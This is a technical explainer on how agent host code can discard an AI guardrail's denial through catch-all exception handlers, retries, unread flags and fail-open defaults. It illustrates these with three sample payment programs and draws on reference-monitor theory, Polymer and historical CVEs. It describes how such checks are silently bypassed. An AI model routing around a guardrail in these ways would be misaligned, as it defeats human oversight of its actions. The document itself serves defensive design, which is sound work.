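# When application code can silently swallow an AI guardrail's block decision

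## How a guardrail's refusal reaches a program and how it gets dropped

An AI guardrail is a check outside a language model's training that can refuse a prompt, a reply or an action the model proposes. Some guardrails are short lists of rules, such as a payment limit. Others are models that read text and return a label. Developers add guardrails because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and outside text, such as a web page or an email, can steer it.

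A guardrail seldom controls an action directly. It returns a decision, and the application code around it has to act on that decision. A line or two of routine error handling in that code can discard a *denial*, which is a decision to block the action, so that a payment the guardrail refused goes out anyway. This can happen without an attacker, and the guardrail's log may even show a correct refusal a fraction of a second before the payment.

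### The four parts of an agent program

An *agent* is a program in which a model chooses actions as well as writing text, but the model cannot carry out those actions itself. In the flow described in OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, the application sends the model a request and a list of tools, and the model may reply with a *tool call*, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. The application then runs the matching code and sends the result back to the model, which either writes its answer or proposes another tool call. For example, one of the guide's tools issues refunds for lost orders. The model writes the call to that tool, and other software moves the money.

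That software is the *host code*, the application or framework code around the model. The part that carries out tool calls is the *dispatcher*. In OpenAI's sample program, the dispatcher is a loop of a few lines that runs the horoscope function if an item in the model's reply is a tool call named `get_horoscope`. The sample has no guardrail. To add one, a developer has to put it between the model's reply and the function, have the host code pass it the proposed action, and make the dispatcher wait for the guardrail's decision.

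*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes a denial before an action, which prevents it, from a denial after the action, which only withholds the result. If the action is a payment, a denial afterward can withhold the receipt but does not bring the money back. The paper warns that a framework that offers only the later kind of denial but still reports "enforcement enabled" will mislead its users.

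### Exceptions and flags

The form in which a denial reaches host code is its *denial signal*, and the commonest forms are the exception and the flag.

A program normally runs its lines in order. When a line cannot do its job, for example because a file is missing or a server does not answer, it can *raise an exception*. The program then skips the lines that would have come next and looks for a *handler*, which is code written to deal with that kind of problem. A handler that deals with an exception *catches* it. In Python, the risky lines go in a `try` block and the handler goes in an `except` block beneath it. According to the official Python tutorial, *Errors and Exceptions*, an exception makes the program skip the rest of the `try` block. If the exception's type matches the handler, the handler runs and then "execution continues after the try/except block". If no handler matches, the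 exception passes outward to the code that called this code. If nothing catches it, the program stops.

Handlers also catch exceptions raised several function calls further down, so a handler at the top of an agent's main loop can catch a denial from a guardrail that the handler's author didn't know about.

A guardrail can also report a denial with a *flag*. The check finishes normally and returns a value with a true-or-false field, such as `blocked`. The program moves on to the next line either way, so the denial has an effect only if somebody wrote an `if` that reads the field. If the programmer forgets to handle the denial, an exception stops the program, whereas a flag lets it continue. Exceptions would therefore be the safer choice in a program with few handlers.

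Real products mix these forms. In the sample code of OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the check sets a flag, `tripwireTriggered`. OpenAI's agent toolkit turns that flag into an exception, and the handler catches only that type and rethrows everything else. The library of Bhardwaj and colleagues translates a denial into whatever the surrounding framework expects, which may be an exception, a returned `false`, or never calling the next step. A denial can also end up as plain text. OpenAI lets an application report a tool's result to the model as any string, including an error code, and leaves the model to interpret it, so a denial sent this way doesn't force the model or the application to comply.

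### A dropped denial and a failed check

Host code *swallows* a denial signal when it catches or ignores the guardrail's refusal and continues as if nothing had been refused. In a *check failure*, the guardrail reaches no decision because it timed out, crashed or returned an answer that the host code could not read. There is no denial to swallow in that case, and the harm comes when the host code treats the lack of a decision as permission.

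Both faults occur in released software. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an optional policy check in the coding agent Gemini CLI treats its own failures as approvals, and that the browser agent Skyvern computes a denial that its dispatch code never reads.

People confuse ignoring a denial with proceeding when no decision arrives, because both let an unapproved action run and a single handler often causes both. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a paper on a policy server for agents, separates them with two settings for each agent role. The *mode* determines what happens to the policy's decisions. In "enforce" mode, a denied call does not run. In "observe" mode, it runs, and the log records both the decision (DENY) and what took effect (ALLOW). The *fail mode* determines what the client does when it gets no decision. Observe mode deliberately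 ignores denials but records them, which is useful for trying out a new policy before anyone depends on it. It is a problem when a program in enforce mode runs denied calls as if it were in observe mode, without anyone having chosen that behavior.

### One refused payment, three programs

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices. The model proposes to pay a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, and the guardrail denies the payment. In the first two programs below, `guardrail.check` raises an exception to signal the denial, and in the last, it returns a result object.

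```python
# Version A: the handler covers only the check
try:
    guardrail.check(payment)
except Exception as err:
    log.warning("guardrail error: %s", err)
send(payment)
```

In version A, the payment goes through. The check raises its exception, the handler logs it, and the program continues past the `try`/`except` block to the next line, which makes the payment. The log shows a warning about a "guardrail error" and then a successful transfer. Someone who reads it later will probably conclude that the guardrail malfunctioned, when in fact it worked correctly and blocked the payment.

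According to Python's tutorial, the usual pattern for a broad handler is to log the exception and then raise it again so that the calling code can handle it. Version A logs the exception but doesn't raise it again. Adding the single word `raise` after the logging would have prevented the payment. Moving the payment into an `else` block, which runs only when the `try` block raises nothing, would also have prevented it.

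```python
# Version B: the handler covers the check and the payment
try:
    guardrail.check(payment)
    send(payment)
except Exception as err:
    log.warning("payment step failed: %s", err)
    queue_for_retry(payment)
```

Here the program doesn't send the money, at least for now, because the exception makes it skip the rest of the block, including the call to `send`. But the program also logs "Payment step failed" when the bank's server is down, so only the text of the exception can distinguish a refusal from a network fault, and only if the guardrail's developers worded it well. The program then tries again, as it would after a network fault.

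Whether the retry does harm depends on what it repeats. If the retry queue calls `send` directly, assuming that everything in the queue has already passed the check, the payment goes through on the second attempt. If it repeats the check and the guardrail is a fixed rule, the payment will be blocked every time and the log will fill up with failures. A guardrail that is a model is less predictable. If it wrongly approves a bad payment 2% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Errors on the same payment are surely correlated, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can't be below the 2% of a single attempt.

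```python
# Version C: nothing reads the result
result = guardrail.check(payment)    # result.blocked is True
log.info("guardrail check complete")
send(payment)
```

In version C, the payment goes through even though the guardrail denied it. The denial is stored in a field that no code reads, and the log shows a completed check followed by a payment, with no warning. This version is the hardest to catch in review because the code does call the guardrail, so a reader will conclude that the payment is checked.

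A denial raised as an exception can disappear even if no handler catches it. Python's `finally` block holds clean-up code that runs whether or not an exception occurs. If that block executes a `return`, `break` or `continue`, Python discards the exception, according to its tutorial. A programmer who puts a `continue` there to move an agent's loop to its next task also drops any denial from the previous task.

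### Why agent code catches everything

Version A looks like good engineering inside a working agent, even if it looks careless as a six-line example. An agent may run for hours and call dozens of outside services, and some of those calls will fail for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a rate limit, an expired login, or a page that will not load. An agent that stopped at every such failure would rarely finish its work. So developers wrap each step in a handler that catches any exception, reports the error to the model as text, and lets it try another way. This is the right response to nearly every exception an agent encounters, but not to a denial, which is meant to stop the work.

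In Python, the catch-all handler is `except Exception`. A Datadog engineer, avara1986 (2026), called it "extremely common in LLM/agent loops" in *fix(ai_guard): fix blocked requests not appearing in APM and LLM Observability*, when explaining why the monitoring company's own guardrail signals a block with a type of exception that such handlers do not catch. That is one engineer's impression, not a count, though it fits how Python works. The Python tutorial describes `Exception` as the parent of all non-fatal exceptions and advises programmers to derive their own types from it. The few types outside that family, such as the one for a user pressing Control-C, indicate that the program should terminate. If a guardrail developer follows the tutorial's advice, a catch-all handler will therefore catch the guardrail's block along with non-fatal errors.

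Agent Assembly's *Handling allow/deny decisions*, a guide to one governance toolkit for agents, tells developers under the heading "A block is not a bug" to treat denials as expected control flow, not as errors to suppress. The toolkit raises one type of exception for a denial and another for an unreachable policy server. Both types descend from a common parent, and the guide recommends a handler for that parent as "a safe backstop". The handler is safe in that it catches both types, but what happens to the payment still depends on the code that follows it.

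### Failing open and failing closed

A system *fails open* if it lets a request or action through when the check fails, and *fails closed* if it blocks the request or action. The idea is much older than language models. MITRE's *CWE-636*, listed in a public catalogue of software weaknesses since 2008, describes failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. The entry attributes this weakness to a wish to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down.

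Often nobody chose how a guardrail should fail. According to tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineer's blog post, almost no team can say which way its guardrail fails, because the behaviour is a by-product of the exception-handling code. A handler that logs the error and continues fails open, and one that turns any guardrail error into a refusal fails closed, whether or not its author thought of it as a safety decision. The "almost no team" claim is opinion, but the payment programs would show the mechanism if the guardrail timed out before reaching a decision.

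When the guardrail times out, version A fails open and pays, because the handler that swallows denials also swallows the timeout. Version B does not pay, and it writes the same log line as for a denial. In version C, if the timeout arrives as an exception, no handler catches it and the program stops before paying. Version C therefore fails closed on a timeout even though it ignores every denial. A team that tests it by switching the guardrail off will see payments stop, and may well wrongly conclude that the program obeys denials.

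Turning on a fail-closed setting in the guardrail's client does not fix version A either. The client will refuse the payment if it gets no answer, but if it raises that refusal as an exception, the handler swallows it too. The setting is still worth having where the host code honours refusals. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a single defect that produces a refusal with the wrong reason in a fail-closed session and no decision in a fail-open one. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Some vendors' defaults do the opposite. The policy server in *No Decision Without a Record* ships with a setting that lets the call run and records the gap. According to Mend's *Error handling*, the company's guardrail library lets the request continue by default and leaves the application to check for an `execution_failed`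 field.

That field exists because a check can end without a verdict. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue for putting such actions in a third state, *unevaluated*. Counting them as compliant makes a system look more reliable than it is, counting them as violations makes it look less reliable, and neither error is visible in the totals. Sample code from Datadog shows how easily this state gets lost. It wraps the call to a text-screening guardrail in one catch-all handler. If the caller wanted the text filtered, the handler withholds it and returns a message that the check failed. If the caller only wanted to know whether the guardrail had found anything, the handler returns the same values as for clean text.

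## Theory: what a check must control for its refusal to bind

In version A of the payment program, the guardrail correctly decides to block the payment, but the money is sent anyway. This can happen because the decision and the payment are separate steps, and the host code controls what happens between them. Security researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s and have given fairly exact conditions under which a program cannot continue after a refusal. Most of those conditions concern where the check sits, so a guardrail can meet them without being very accurate, and accuracy does not make up for being in the wrong place.

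### The reference monitor

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some users might write hostile programs, so the design could not rely on users' programs to follow any rule. Anderson recommended a *reference monitor*, an idea the study's second volume traces to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

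A reference monitor stands between a program and the resource it tries to use, but the guardrail in version A only returns an answer, and the host code then calls `send` or doesn't. Version A otherwise seems to do fairly well by this standard, since it calls the guardrail before every payment and nobody has tampered with the guardrail.

Under a rule in Anderson's study, if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The host code in version A can reach the bank regardless of the guardrail's decision, so by the same reasoning it belongs to the security apparatus. So does every handler, retry queue and library that could catch the exception as it propagates. That is a lot of code to verify, and it changes whenever somebody edits a handler.

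The study's example is the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, then the check, with its supporting software, came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

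Testing does not solve the size problem. Anderson pointed out that if hired intruders fail to break into a system, the owners still do not know whether it is secure. Likewise, a company that runs its payment agent for a month without losing a denial has learned little about the handlers that never ran.

### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Two design principles from 1975 apply more directly to the payment programs. One is *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system denies access unless a rule allows it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a bug will probably cause the system to refuse something it should allow, and somebody will soon complain. In a system that allows whatever no rule forbids, a bug will probably let through something that should be refused, and nobody may notice in normal use.

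Version A sends the payment unless the check raises an exception that no other code swallows. `send` therefore runs the same way after an approval, after a swallowed denial, and when somebody has deleted the check by accident. If `send` instead required proof of approval, a lost denial would leave it without that proof, and the payment would not go out.

*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The retry queue in version B is a recovery path, so it breaks this principle if it calls `send` directly. The principle also requires treating stored check results with suspicion, because they can go out of date. Suppose the guardrail approves a supplier on Monday, the program stores the approval, and the supplier's bank details change on Tuesday. Unless something cancels the stored approval, Wednesday's payment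 goes to an account the guardrail never checked.

Neither principle is absolute. A design may have a good reason to break one, but somebody should then review it closely.

### A monitor that can halt the program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and terminating the program before it takes a forbidden one. The monitor's decision can depend only on the steps taken so far and the one about to be taken, not on later steps or other possible runs.

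Let σ be a run of the program, σ[..i] its first i steps, and P(σ) the statement that σ is acceptable. Schneider showed that under an enforceable policy, whether a run is acceptable must depend on that run alone. Violations must also be permanent, so if a partial run τ is unacceptable, every continuation of it is too (¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for all σ). The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow an unacceptable partial run on the assumption that later steps will make it acceptable. Every unacceptable run must also become unacceptable after finitely many steps (¬P(σ) ⇒ ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i). Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which state that some "bad thing" never happens.

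"No payment after a denial" is a safety property because once the payment has gone out, nothing the program does later can make the run acceptable. "Every approved payment eventually goes out" is not a safety property, because a program that hasn't paid yet might still pay later. This kind of monitor can block payments but cannot make a program pay.

Schneider describes such policies with *security automata*. An automaton of this kind has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and step. If there is no next state, the automaton rejects the step. Schneider's simplest example forbids sending a message after reading a file. With a denial in place of the file read and a payment in place of the message, it becomes an automaton for "no payment after a denial". It starts in the state `clear`:

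| Current state | Program's next step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `clear` | a denial | move to `denied` |
| `clear` | anything else | stay in `clear` |
| `denied` | a payment | no next state, so the monitor halts the program |
| `denied` | anything else | stay in `denied` |

In symbols, δ(clear, deny) = {denied} and δ(denied, pay) = ∅.

This version is too strict for a real accounts department, because one denial blocks every later payment. A finer version keeps a set D of denied payments. Denying payment p adds p to D, and p can be paid only if it is not in D. The set D is an example of *enforcement state*, the stored record of what has been allowed or denied that later steps must follow.

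The finer version has to recognize when two payments are the same. If a retry gives the payment a new reference number, the program may treat it as a new payment that isn't in D. The definition of "payment" matters too, because an agent that can issue refunds or run shell commands probably has several ways to move money. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the policy must cover them all.

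### When the program can catch the halt

To enforce a policy, the monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. Before each step, it checks whether the automaton has a transition for that step. If so, the program takes the step and the automaton updates its state. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program.

Schneider writes that this requires the monitor to have "sufficient control over the target to stop further automaton input symbols", which here means further steps of the program. Some safety properties are unenforceable because monitors lack this control. For example, no monitor can guarantee that a user never waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because stopping the program does not stop time.

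Version A also lacks this control. Its run looks like this:

```text
Step   What the program does          Automaton
1      proposes the payment           clear
2      receives the denial            denied
3      catches it and logs a warning  denied
4      calls send(payment)            no next state
```

A real monitor would end the program before step 4. Version A has only the exception from step 2, which the program has caught by step 3. No monitor is present at step 4, so the forbidden step happens. Schneider's theorem does not apply to version A because the program can catch the exception and keep running.

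Schneider also assumes that the program cannot corrupt the automaton or write to its state. If the host code keeps D in an ordinary variable and clears it when a task restarts, the monitor loses its record of the denial and may allow the payment on the second attempt, even if it checks every call to `send`.

A guardrail can block a step without halting the program, which matters when an agent has forty other invoices to process. Schneider notes that a monitor could notify the program that it has attempted a forbidden step and let it substitute another. Giving monitors this option would not change which policies they can enforce. Requiring them always to notify and never to halt would rule out some of those policies, though Schneider leaves open how much this matters in practice. In either case, the notice replaces the forbidden step, whereas in version A the forbidden step still runs after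 the notice.

### Edit automata and Polymer

*Edit automata* make substitution precise. Schneider's automata accept or reject a run, while an edit automaton takes the program's attempted actions as input and outputs the actions that actually happen. It can stop the run, suppress one action and let the program continue, or insert actions of its own. Given the run from version A, it could drop the payment and keep everything else, or replace the payment with a message to the accounts department.

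The extra power doesn't let the automaton enforce more than safety properties if any sequence of actions can occur and it must pass every acceptable run through unchanged as it happens. It can enforce more when it may replace a run with an equivalent one. Suppose a policy requires an authenticated login, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. The automaton can then suppress the unauthenticated login and wait. If the authenticated login follows, the effect is the same, and if it doesn't, the user never gets in. But suppression, like halting, requires control over the action, so an automaton that cannot intercept a program's actions on a device cannot edit them.

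The researchers who defined edit automata also built a working system on the idea. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2005), in *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*, describe a language and toolset for controlling Java programs. Polymer rewrites a program's compiled code, and the Java libraries it uses, so that control passes to a policy whenever the program is about to call a security-sensitive method. The policy answers with one of six suggestions:

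| Suggestion | Does the action run? | Does the program continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | yes | yes |
| OK | yes | yes |
| Insert | not yet: other code runs, then the policy decides again | yes |
| Replace | no: the program gets a value chosen by the policy | yes |
| Exception | no | yes, if it catches the exception |
| Halt | no | no |

Polymer raises an ordinary Java `SecurityException`, and Bauer and colleagues expect programs to catch it and carry on. In their example, an email program tries to create an executable file from an attachment, and the policy raises an exception instead of shutting the program down. The file is not created, however well or badly the program handles the exception.

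The formal rules in the paper confirm this. When a program invokes a monitored function, the rules first query the policy, and only the "irrelevant" and "OK" branches contain the body of the function. The "exception" branch lets the policy do its own bookkeeping and then raises the exception, without running the function. In Python, leaving out the bookkeeping and some of the suggestions, the order would be roughly:

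```python
def send(payment):
    answer = policy.query(payment)
    if answer == "ok":
        return original_send(payment)
    if answer == "exception":
        raise SecurityException()
    stop_program()
```

If version A used this `send`, its handler could swallow the guardrail's first exception and the program would still be unable to pay, because the call to `send` would query the policy again and `original_send` would never run. This works only if the host code cannot call `original_send` directly, which is why Polymer rewrites the compiled code instead of relying on programmers to call the right function.

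The same order of events determines what happens when the policy itself crashes. Bauer and colleagues note that an uncaught exception in the policy passes into the application. If the policy crashes during the query, the action never runs, so the system fails closed. If it crashes in its `result` method, which processes the outcome of an action, the action has already run. They also acknowledge that Polymer allows every action at start-up while the real policy is loading.

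Policies can also overrule one another, which is why the paper calls their decisions suggestions. One way to combine two policies is to follow the more restrictive suggestion. Another is to check one policy first and, if it rejects the action, use the second policy's suggestion instead. The email system used this second method to combine a policy that allowed only web connections with one that allowed only mail connections, so that both kinds would work. Polymer can therefore discard one policy's denial, but only if someone has written that rule into the policy, not because of a stray handler in the application.

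For their main trial, Bauer and colleagues wrote about 1,800 lines of policy for Pooka, an email program with roughly 50,000 lines of source code, which they neither read nor changed. They report extensive testing but give no count of attempted violations, so the trial is better evidence that the approach is practical than that it stops every violation. Still, the refusals did not depend on Pooka's programmers writing good handlers or knowing about Polymer.

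### A refused system call

Operating systems have worked this way for decades. A program cannot open a file or a network connection by itself, so it makes a *system call* to ask the operating system to do it. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* explains that the operating system's access enforcement mechanism authorizes such requests. Schneider points out that checks on files add little overhead because every file operation already passes through the operating system.

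Suppose a program tries to delete a file without permission. The operating system returns an error code, which Python turns into a `PermissionError`. The program can catch that exception with the same careless handler as in version A, log a vague warning and continue, but the file will still be there.

Swallowing the error can still do harm. The program may report to its user that it has deleted the file, or go on to a later step that assumes the file is gone. In both cases the program wrongly treats the deletion as done, but the protected file is intact. Similarly, the agent in the payment example might report a payment it never made. The money would still be in the account, though the false report would be embarrassing, and perhaps expensive if a supplier stopped deliveries.

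An operating system cannot take over the guardrail's job because it deals in files, processes and connections, and a payment to a fraudster looks much like a payment to a supplier when both are encrypted messages to the same bank. Schneider points out that operating-system concepts are often too coarse, and that finer policies need the application's own state and vocabulary. A payment guardrail needs information about invoices and changed bank details, so developers have to build the check at the application level and give it the kind of control that the operating system has over files. Some agent designs do this by placing the check where the tool call runs.

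### If the host ignores the signal, does the action still happen?

A refusal binds only if it stops the action; otherwise it is advice. The action still happens in versions A and C, but not after a refused system call or an exception from Polymer. Version A and Polymer both use exceptions that a program can catch, so the form of the signal doesn't determine whether the refusal binds.

Version B shows why the question has to cover any host code that somebody might plausibly write, not just the code shown. Its exception stops the first attempt only because `send` is in the same `try` block as the check. If a colleague moves `send` below the block, version B will pay on the first attempt. That edit doesn't change the guardrail, so the protection came from the layout of the host code.

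Whether a refusal binds can also depend on the route to the action. A check inside the payment tool may bind every call to that tool but have no effect on a shell command that reaches the bank another way. A guardrail whose refusals bind can still make wrong decisions, such as approving a fraudulent invoice.

This theory establishes which designs can keep a refusal in force and what they must control to do so. Proofs about automata can't show how many programmers have written version A, so estimating that rate requires evidence from real code.

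## Vulnerability records and code studies from ordinary software

Programs checked passwords, signatures and certificates long before they checked the output of models. Like guardrails, these older checks depend on other code to act on their results. When a mistake in that code endangers users, it often gets a CVE number, an identifier in a public list of known vulnerabilities. The four CVEs below all come from code written in C, which has no exceptions, so a function usually reports an error through its return value.

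### Four checks that gave the wrong answer

Apple's "goto fail" flaw (CVE-2014-1266) was in the code that iPhones and Macs used to verify a server's signature when opening an encrypted connection. With shortened names, it looked like this:

```c
if ((err = hash_update(params)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = hash_final(&digest)) != 0)
    goto fail;
err = verify_signature(digest, signature);

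fail:
    free_buffers();
    return err;
```

In C, an `if` without braces controls only the next statement, so the second `goto fail` runs whenever the program reaches it. That line jumps past the signature check to the clean-up code. The previous step succeeded, so `err` is still 0, which means "no error", and the function reports success without checking the signature. The label makes the bug harder to spot, because successful connections also exit through `fail`. Apple fixed the flaw in February 2014 by removing the extra line.

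In this case the check never reached a decision, so there was no denial to drop, and the program treated the lack of a decision as approval. Under fail-safe defaults, `err` would have started as "not verified", and the stray jump would have blocked good connections instead.

The encryption library OpenSSL also treated an error during a check as approval (CVE-2008-5077). Its function for checking signatures returns 1 for a good signature, 0 for a bad one and −1 if an error prevents the check from finishing. Several callers inside the library treated the result as simply true or false. C counts every number except 0 as true, so these callers accepted −1 as a good signature. The fix was to reject any result that was not positive. The fault appeared only when the check hit an error, so a programmer who tested these callers with an ordinary forged signature would have seen the code reject it.

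*Automatically Detecting Error Handling Bugs using Error Specifications* (Jana, Kang and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar flaw in another encryption library, GnuTLS (CVE-2014-0092). A website proves its identity with a certificate, which a certificate authority has to sign. One GnuTLS function checked whether the signer was an authority, and returned a negative number if it ran into an error. The function that called it rejected the certificate only if the result was 0, so when it received a negative number, it carried on and reported the certificate as valid. The flaw affected every program that used GnuTLS to check certificates. The developers fixed it by making the first function return 0 after an error.

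The MySQL database had a bug that could drop a login denial after the password check had produced it (CVE-2012-2122). At login, the server compared a value derived from the user's password with the value it expected. The comparison function returned 0 for a match and a nonzero number for a mismatch. MySQL stored that number in one byte, which keeps only the remainder after division by 256. If the comparison returned 512, for example, the byte held 0, and the server let the user in. Only some builds of MySQL used a comparison function that returned such large numbers. The fix converted the result to a yes or no before storing it.

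MySQL's denial disappeared when the program converted it from one type to another, not because a handler swallowed it. A guardrail's answer can disappear the same way. If a Python program receives the text `"false"` in a field named `allowed` and tests it with an `if`, the test succeeds, because Python treats any non-empty text as true.

These records show that such mistakes reach important, widely used software, but they can't show how often. They include only flaws that somebody found and reported, and they don't count the checks that work, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Researchers also examine famous encryption libraries more closely than most code.

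### Certificate checks that callers misread

A return value is harder to use correctly when a library reports refusals in more than one way. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested how programs other than web browsers check certificates in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012). They connected payment libraries, instant messengers, banking apps and cloud tools to a test server that presented three certificates the programs should refuse. Two were not backed by a certificate authority, and one was genuine but belonged to a different website. If a program connected anyway, the researchers looked for the cause in its source code, or reverse-engineered it if the source was closed.

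The instant messenger Trillian had the same fault as version C of the payment program. It used OpenSSL, which by default does not stop a connection when the certificate is bad. OpenSSL's connecting function returns 1, for success, and the application must make a separate call to get the result of the certificate check. Trillian never made that call, so it accepted any certificate and put its users' Google, Yahoo and Windows Live passwords at risk. Someone had reported a related fault in 2009, and Trillian's developers had supposedly fixed it, but Georgiev and colleagues found the check still broken for every service.

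The text browser Lynx checked the result of certificate validation, but incorrectly. It used a GnuTLS function that returns a negative number for some errors. For others, including a certificate from an untrusted authority, the function returns 0 and reports the problem in a separate status code. Lynx checked the status code only when the return value was negative, so neither of its two tests for an unknown issuer ran when the issuer was unknown.

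Georgiev and colleagues advise library developers to report errors in one clean, consistent way. Exceptions alone would not be enough. For example, Java's standard library throws an exception if a certificate's name check fails, but silently skips the check if the setting that names the protocol is empty. Some Java interfaces fill in that setting and others leave it blank. The warning about this is deep inside a reference guide, and many Java programs used an interface that leaves the setting blank and did not check the name themselves.

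The data-transfer library cURL had a different trap in the option that controls whether the name on a certificate must match the server's. The default value, 2, required a match, while 1 only required the certificate to contain some name. Amazon's payment library for PHP set the option to `true`, which PHP converts to 1, and so disabled the check it meant to enable. PayPal did the same in April 2012, in a release meant to repair an earlier version that had disabled certificate checks altogether. Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad". In a mailing-list post also titled *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, cURL's maintainer, Stenberg (2012), took the option's three values to be the only reason for that remark.

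Amazon's and PayPal's code ran a weaker check than the developers intended and acted correctly on the result. A review that only traces what happens to denials would miss this flaw, because the weaker check never denies a certificate for belonging to the wrong website.

In several programs, the fault was in a layer their own developers did not write. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a Java library for web connections, did not check names. Version 4 did, but years after its release, popular toolkits still shipped with version 3, which made applications built on them insecure too. Other developers turned the check off on purpose, often to get past an error during testing, and some forgot to turn it back on. The Android app of Chase, a large US bank, replaced the standard certificate check with code that returned before its call to the real check, so it never checked who had issued the certificate.

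Georgiev and colleagues chose which programs to study and give no failure rate, so their findings can't be used to estimate what share of software had these faults in 2012. But the mistakes were easy to find. Many of the programs had evidently never been tested with a certificate other than the expected one, and a single test with the wrong certificate would have exposed the fault. The equivalent test for a guardrail is to have it deny a harmless test payment and then check whether the money moves.

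### An automatic search for mishandled errors

Jana and colleagues searched for mistakes like the one in GnuTLS with a tool named EPEX. It starts with a list of functions that can fail and the values each one returns when it does. The researchers wrote this list by hand, which took one person about a day for 256 functions. EPEX then assumes that a function has failed and checks the paths its caller could take next. It accepts a path if the caller passes on an error value, stops the program with an error code, or logs the error. Otherwise, it flags a possible bug.

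As a last step, EPEX drops its warnings about a function if it has found no caller that handles that function's errors properly. This removes many false alarms, since some errors don't matter. It also means EPEX doesn't report a mistake that every caller makes.

The researchers ran EPEX on 867,000 lines of C from four encryption libraries and five applications that use encryption, including cURL and Lynx. They checked its 130 reports by hand, rejected 28 and counted the other 102 as new bugs, 90 of them in the libraries. EPEX examined 2,207 function calls, so it found roughly one bug for every 22 calls. That rate is high for security code, some of which its developers regularly checked with commercial bug-finding tools. But the researchers picked functions that can fail and, in the libraries, ones that other code calls often, so the rate does not apply to function calls in general.

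Years after OpenSSL's 2008 flaw, programmers were still making the mistake behind it with another OpenSSL function that had more than one return value for failure. The function generated unpredictable numbers and returned 1 on success and either 0 or −1 if the numbers were not safe to use. One caller checked only for negative values and another only for −1, so both accepted a 0. EPEX found 21 places in OpenSSL that mishandled this function's errors.

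Some callers detect an error but fail to pass it on. OpenSSL's code for one password protocol detects a failed calculation and correctly jumps to its clean-up lines, but then returns a number that it created and never filled in. The calling code treats an empty result as the sign of failure, so it accepts this number as valid.

A similar bug in GnuTLS could hide a denial. Certificate authorities publish dated notices when they revoke certificates. If GnuTLS could not read a notice's date, it set the date to −1 but still returned "success". The calling code checked only the return value, so it compared −1 with the current time and treated the notice as far too old. Depending on its settings, GnuTLS could then ignore a new notice that a certificate had been revoked.

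Jana and colleagues report that at least 53 of the 102 bugs broke security guarantees. They base this count on reading the code rather than on known attacks, so it measures how serious the defects could be, not how much harm they did. Developers confirmed almost all the bugs the paper describes.

EPEX was less accurate on applications, where half of its 24 reports were false alarms. Jana and colleagues give several reasons, including that users can configure an application to ignore certain errors and that application developers often prefer to continue with a substitute value instead of stopping. A tool can't easily tell such a choice from an oversight. Anyone who searched agent code for dropped denials would face the same difficulty, because a program that proceeds after a denial might be running a trial of a new policy.

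### Handlers that only write to the log

EPEX counts a logged error as handled, so by its standard, version A of the payment program handles the guardrail's denial correctly. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), a study of server software, instead counts a handler that only logs an error as ignoring it.

They studied five systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. From the developers' bug trackers, they randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010. They read the reports, logs and code for each failure, and two people classified it separately. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data.

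Bad error handling played a part in 44 of the 48, or 92%. Typically, the program detected a minor problem, such as a network fault, and signalled an error it could have survived, but the error-handling code turned it into a catastrophic failure. Among the other 150 failures, only 25% involved bad error handling. An older study of IBM's MVS operating system, which Yuan and colleagues cite, attributed 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact failures to faulty recovery code.

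A quarter of the catastrophic failures came from code that ignored an error outright. In one HBase failure, the database was splitting a large table into two. The file system returned an error after the database had removed the old table from its index but before it had created the new ones. The handler only logged "split failed", and users lost the data. The program caught the exception, as version A does, and continued as though the step had worked.

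The developers fixed the HBase bug by adding a retry, which was right for a flaky file system but would be wrong for a denial. A programmer who applied the same fix to every log-only handler would turn version A of the payment program into something like version B.

Catch-all handlers also failed by doing too much, whereas HBase's handler did too little. In HDFS, a handler was meant to shut down a storage node if its software version didn't match the rest of the system. But it treated every exception the same way, so a brief glitch in the central server shut down all the nodes. Mistakes of this kind caused 8% of the catastrophic failures, which is a reason not to fix swallowed denials by making an agent stop at every exception.

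Yuan and colleagues found that in all but one of the catastrophic cases, the developers had anticipated the error and written code to check for it, but the code then handled it incorrectly. They suggest that the checks were there partly because Java, the language of four of the five systems, requires programmers to write handlers for many exceptions. One handler in HBase contained only the comment "Will never happen", although the exception could happen when a number grew too large. A comment in another handler, in the cloud-management system CloudStack, read "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." The researchers then checked their own bug-finding tool and found five empty handlers, which they had written only to get the code to compile.

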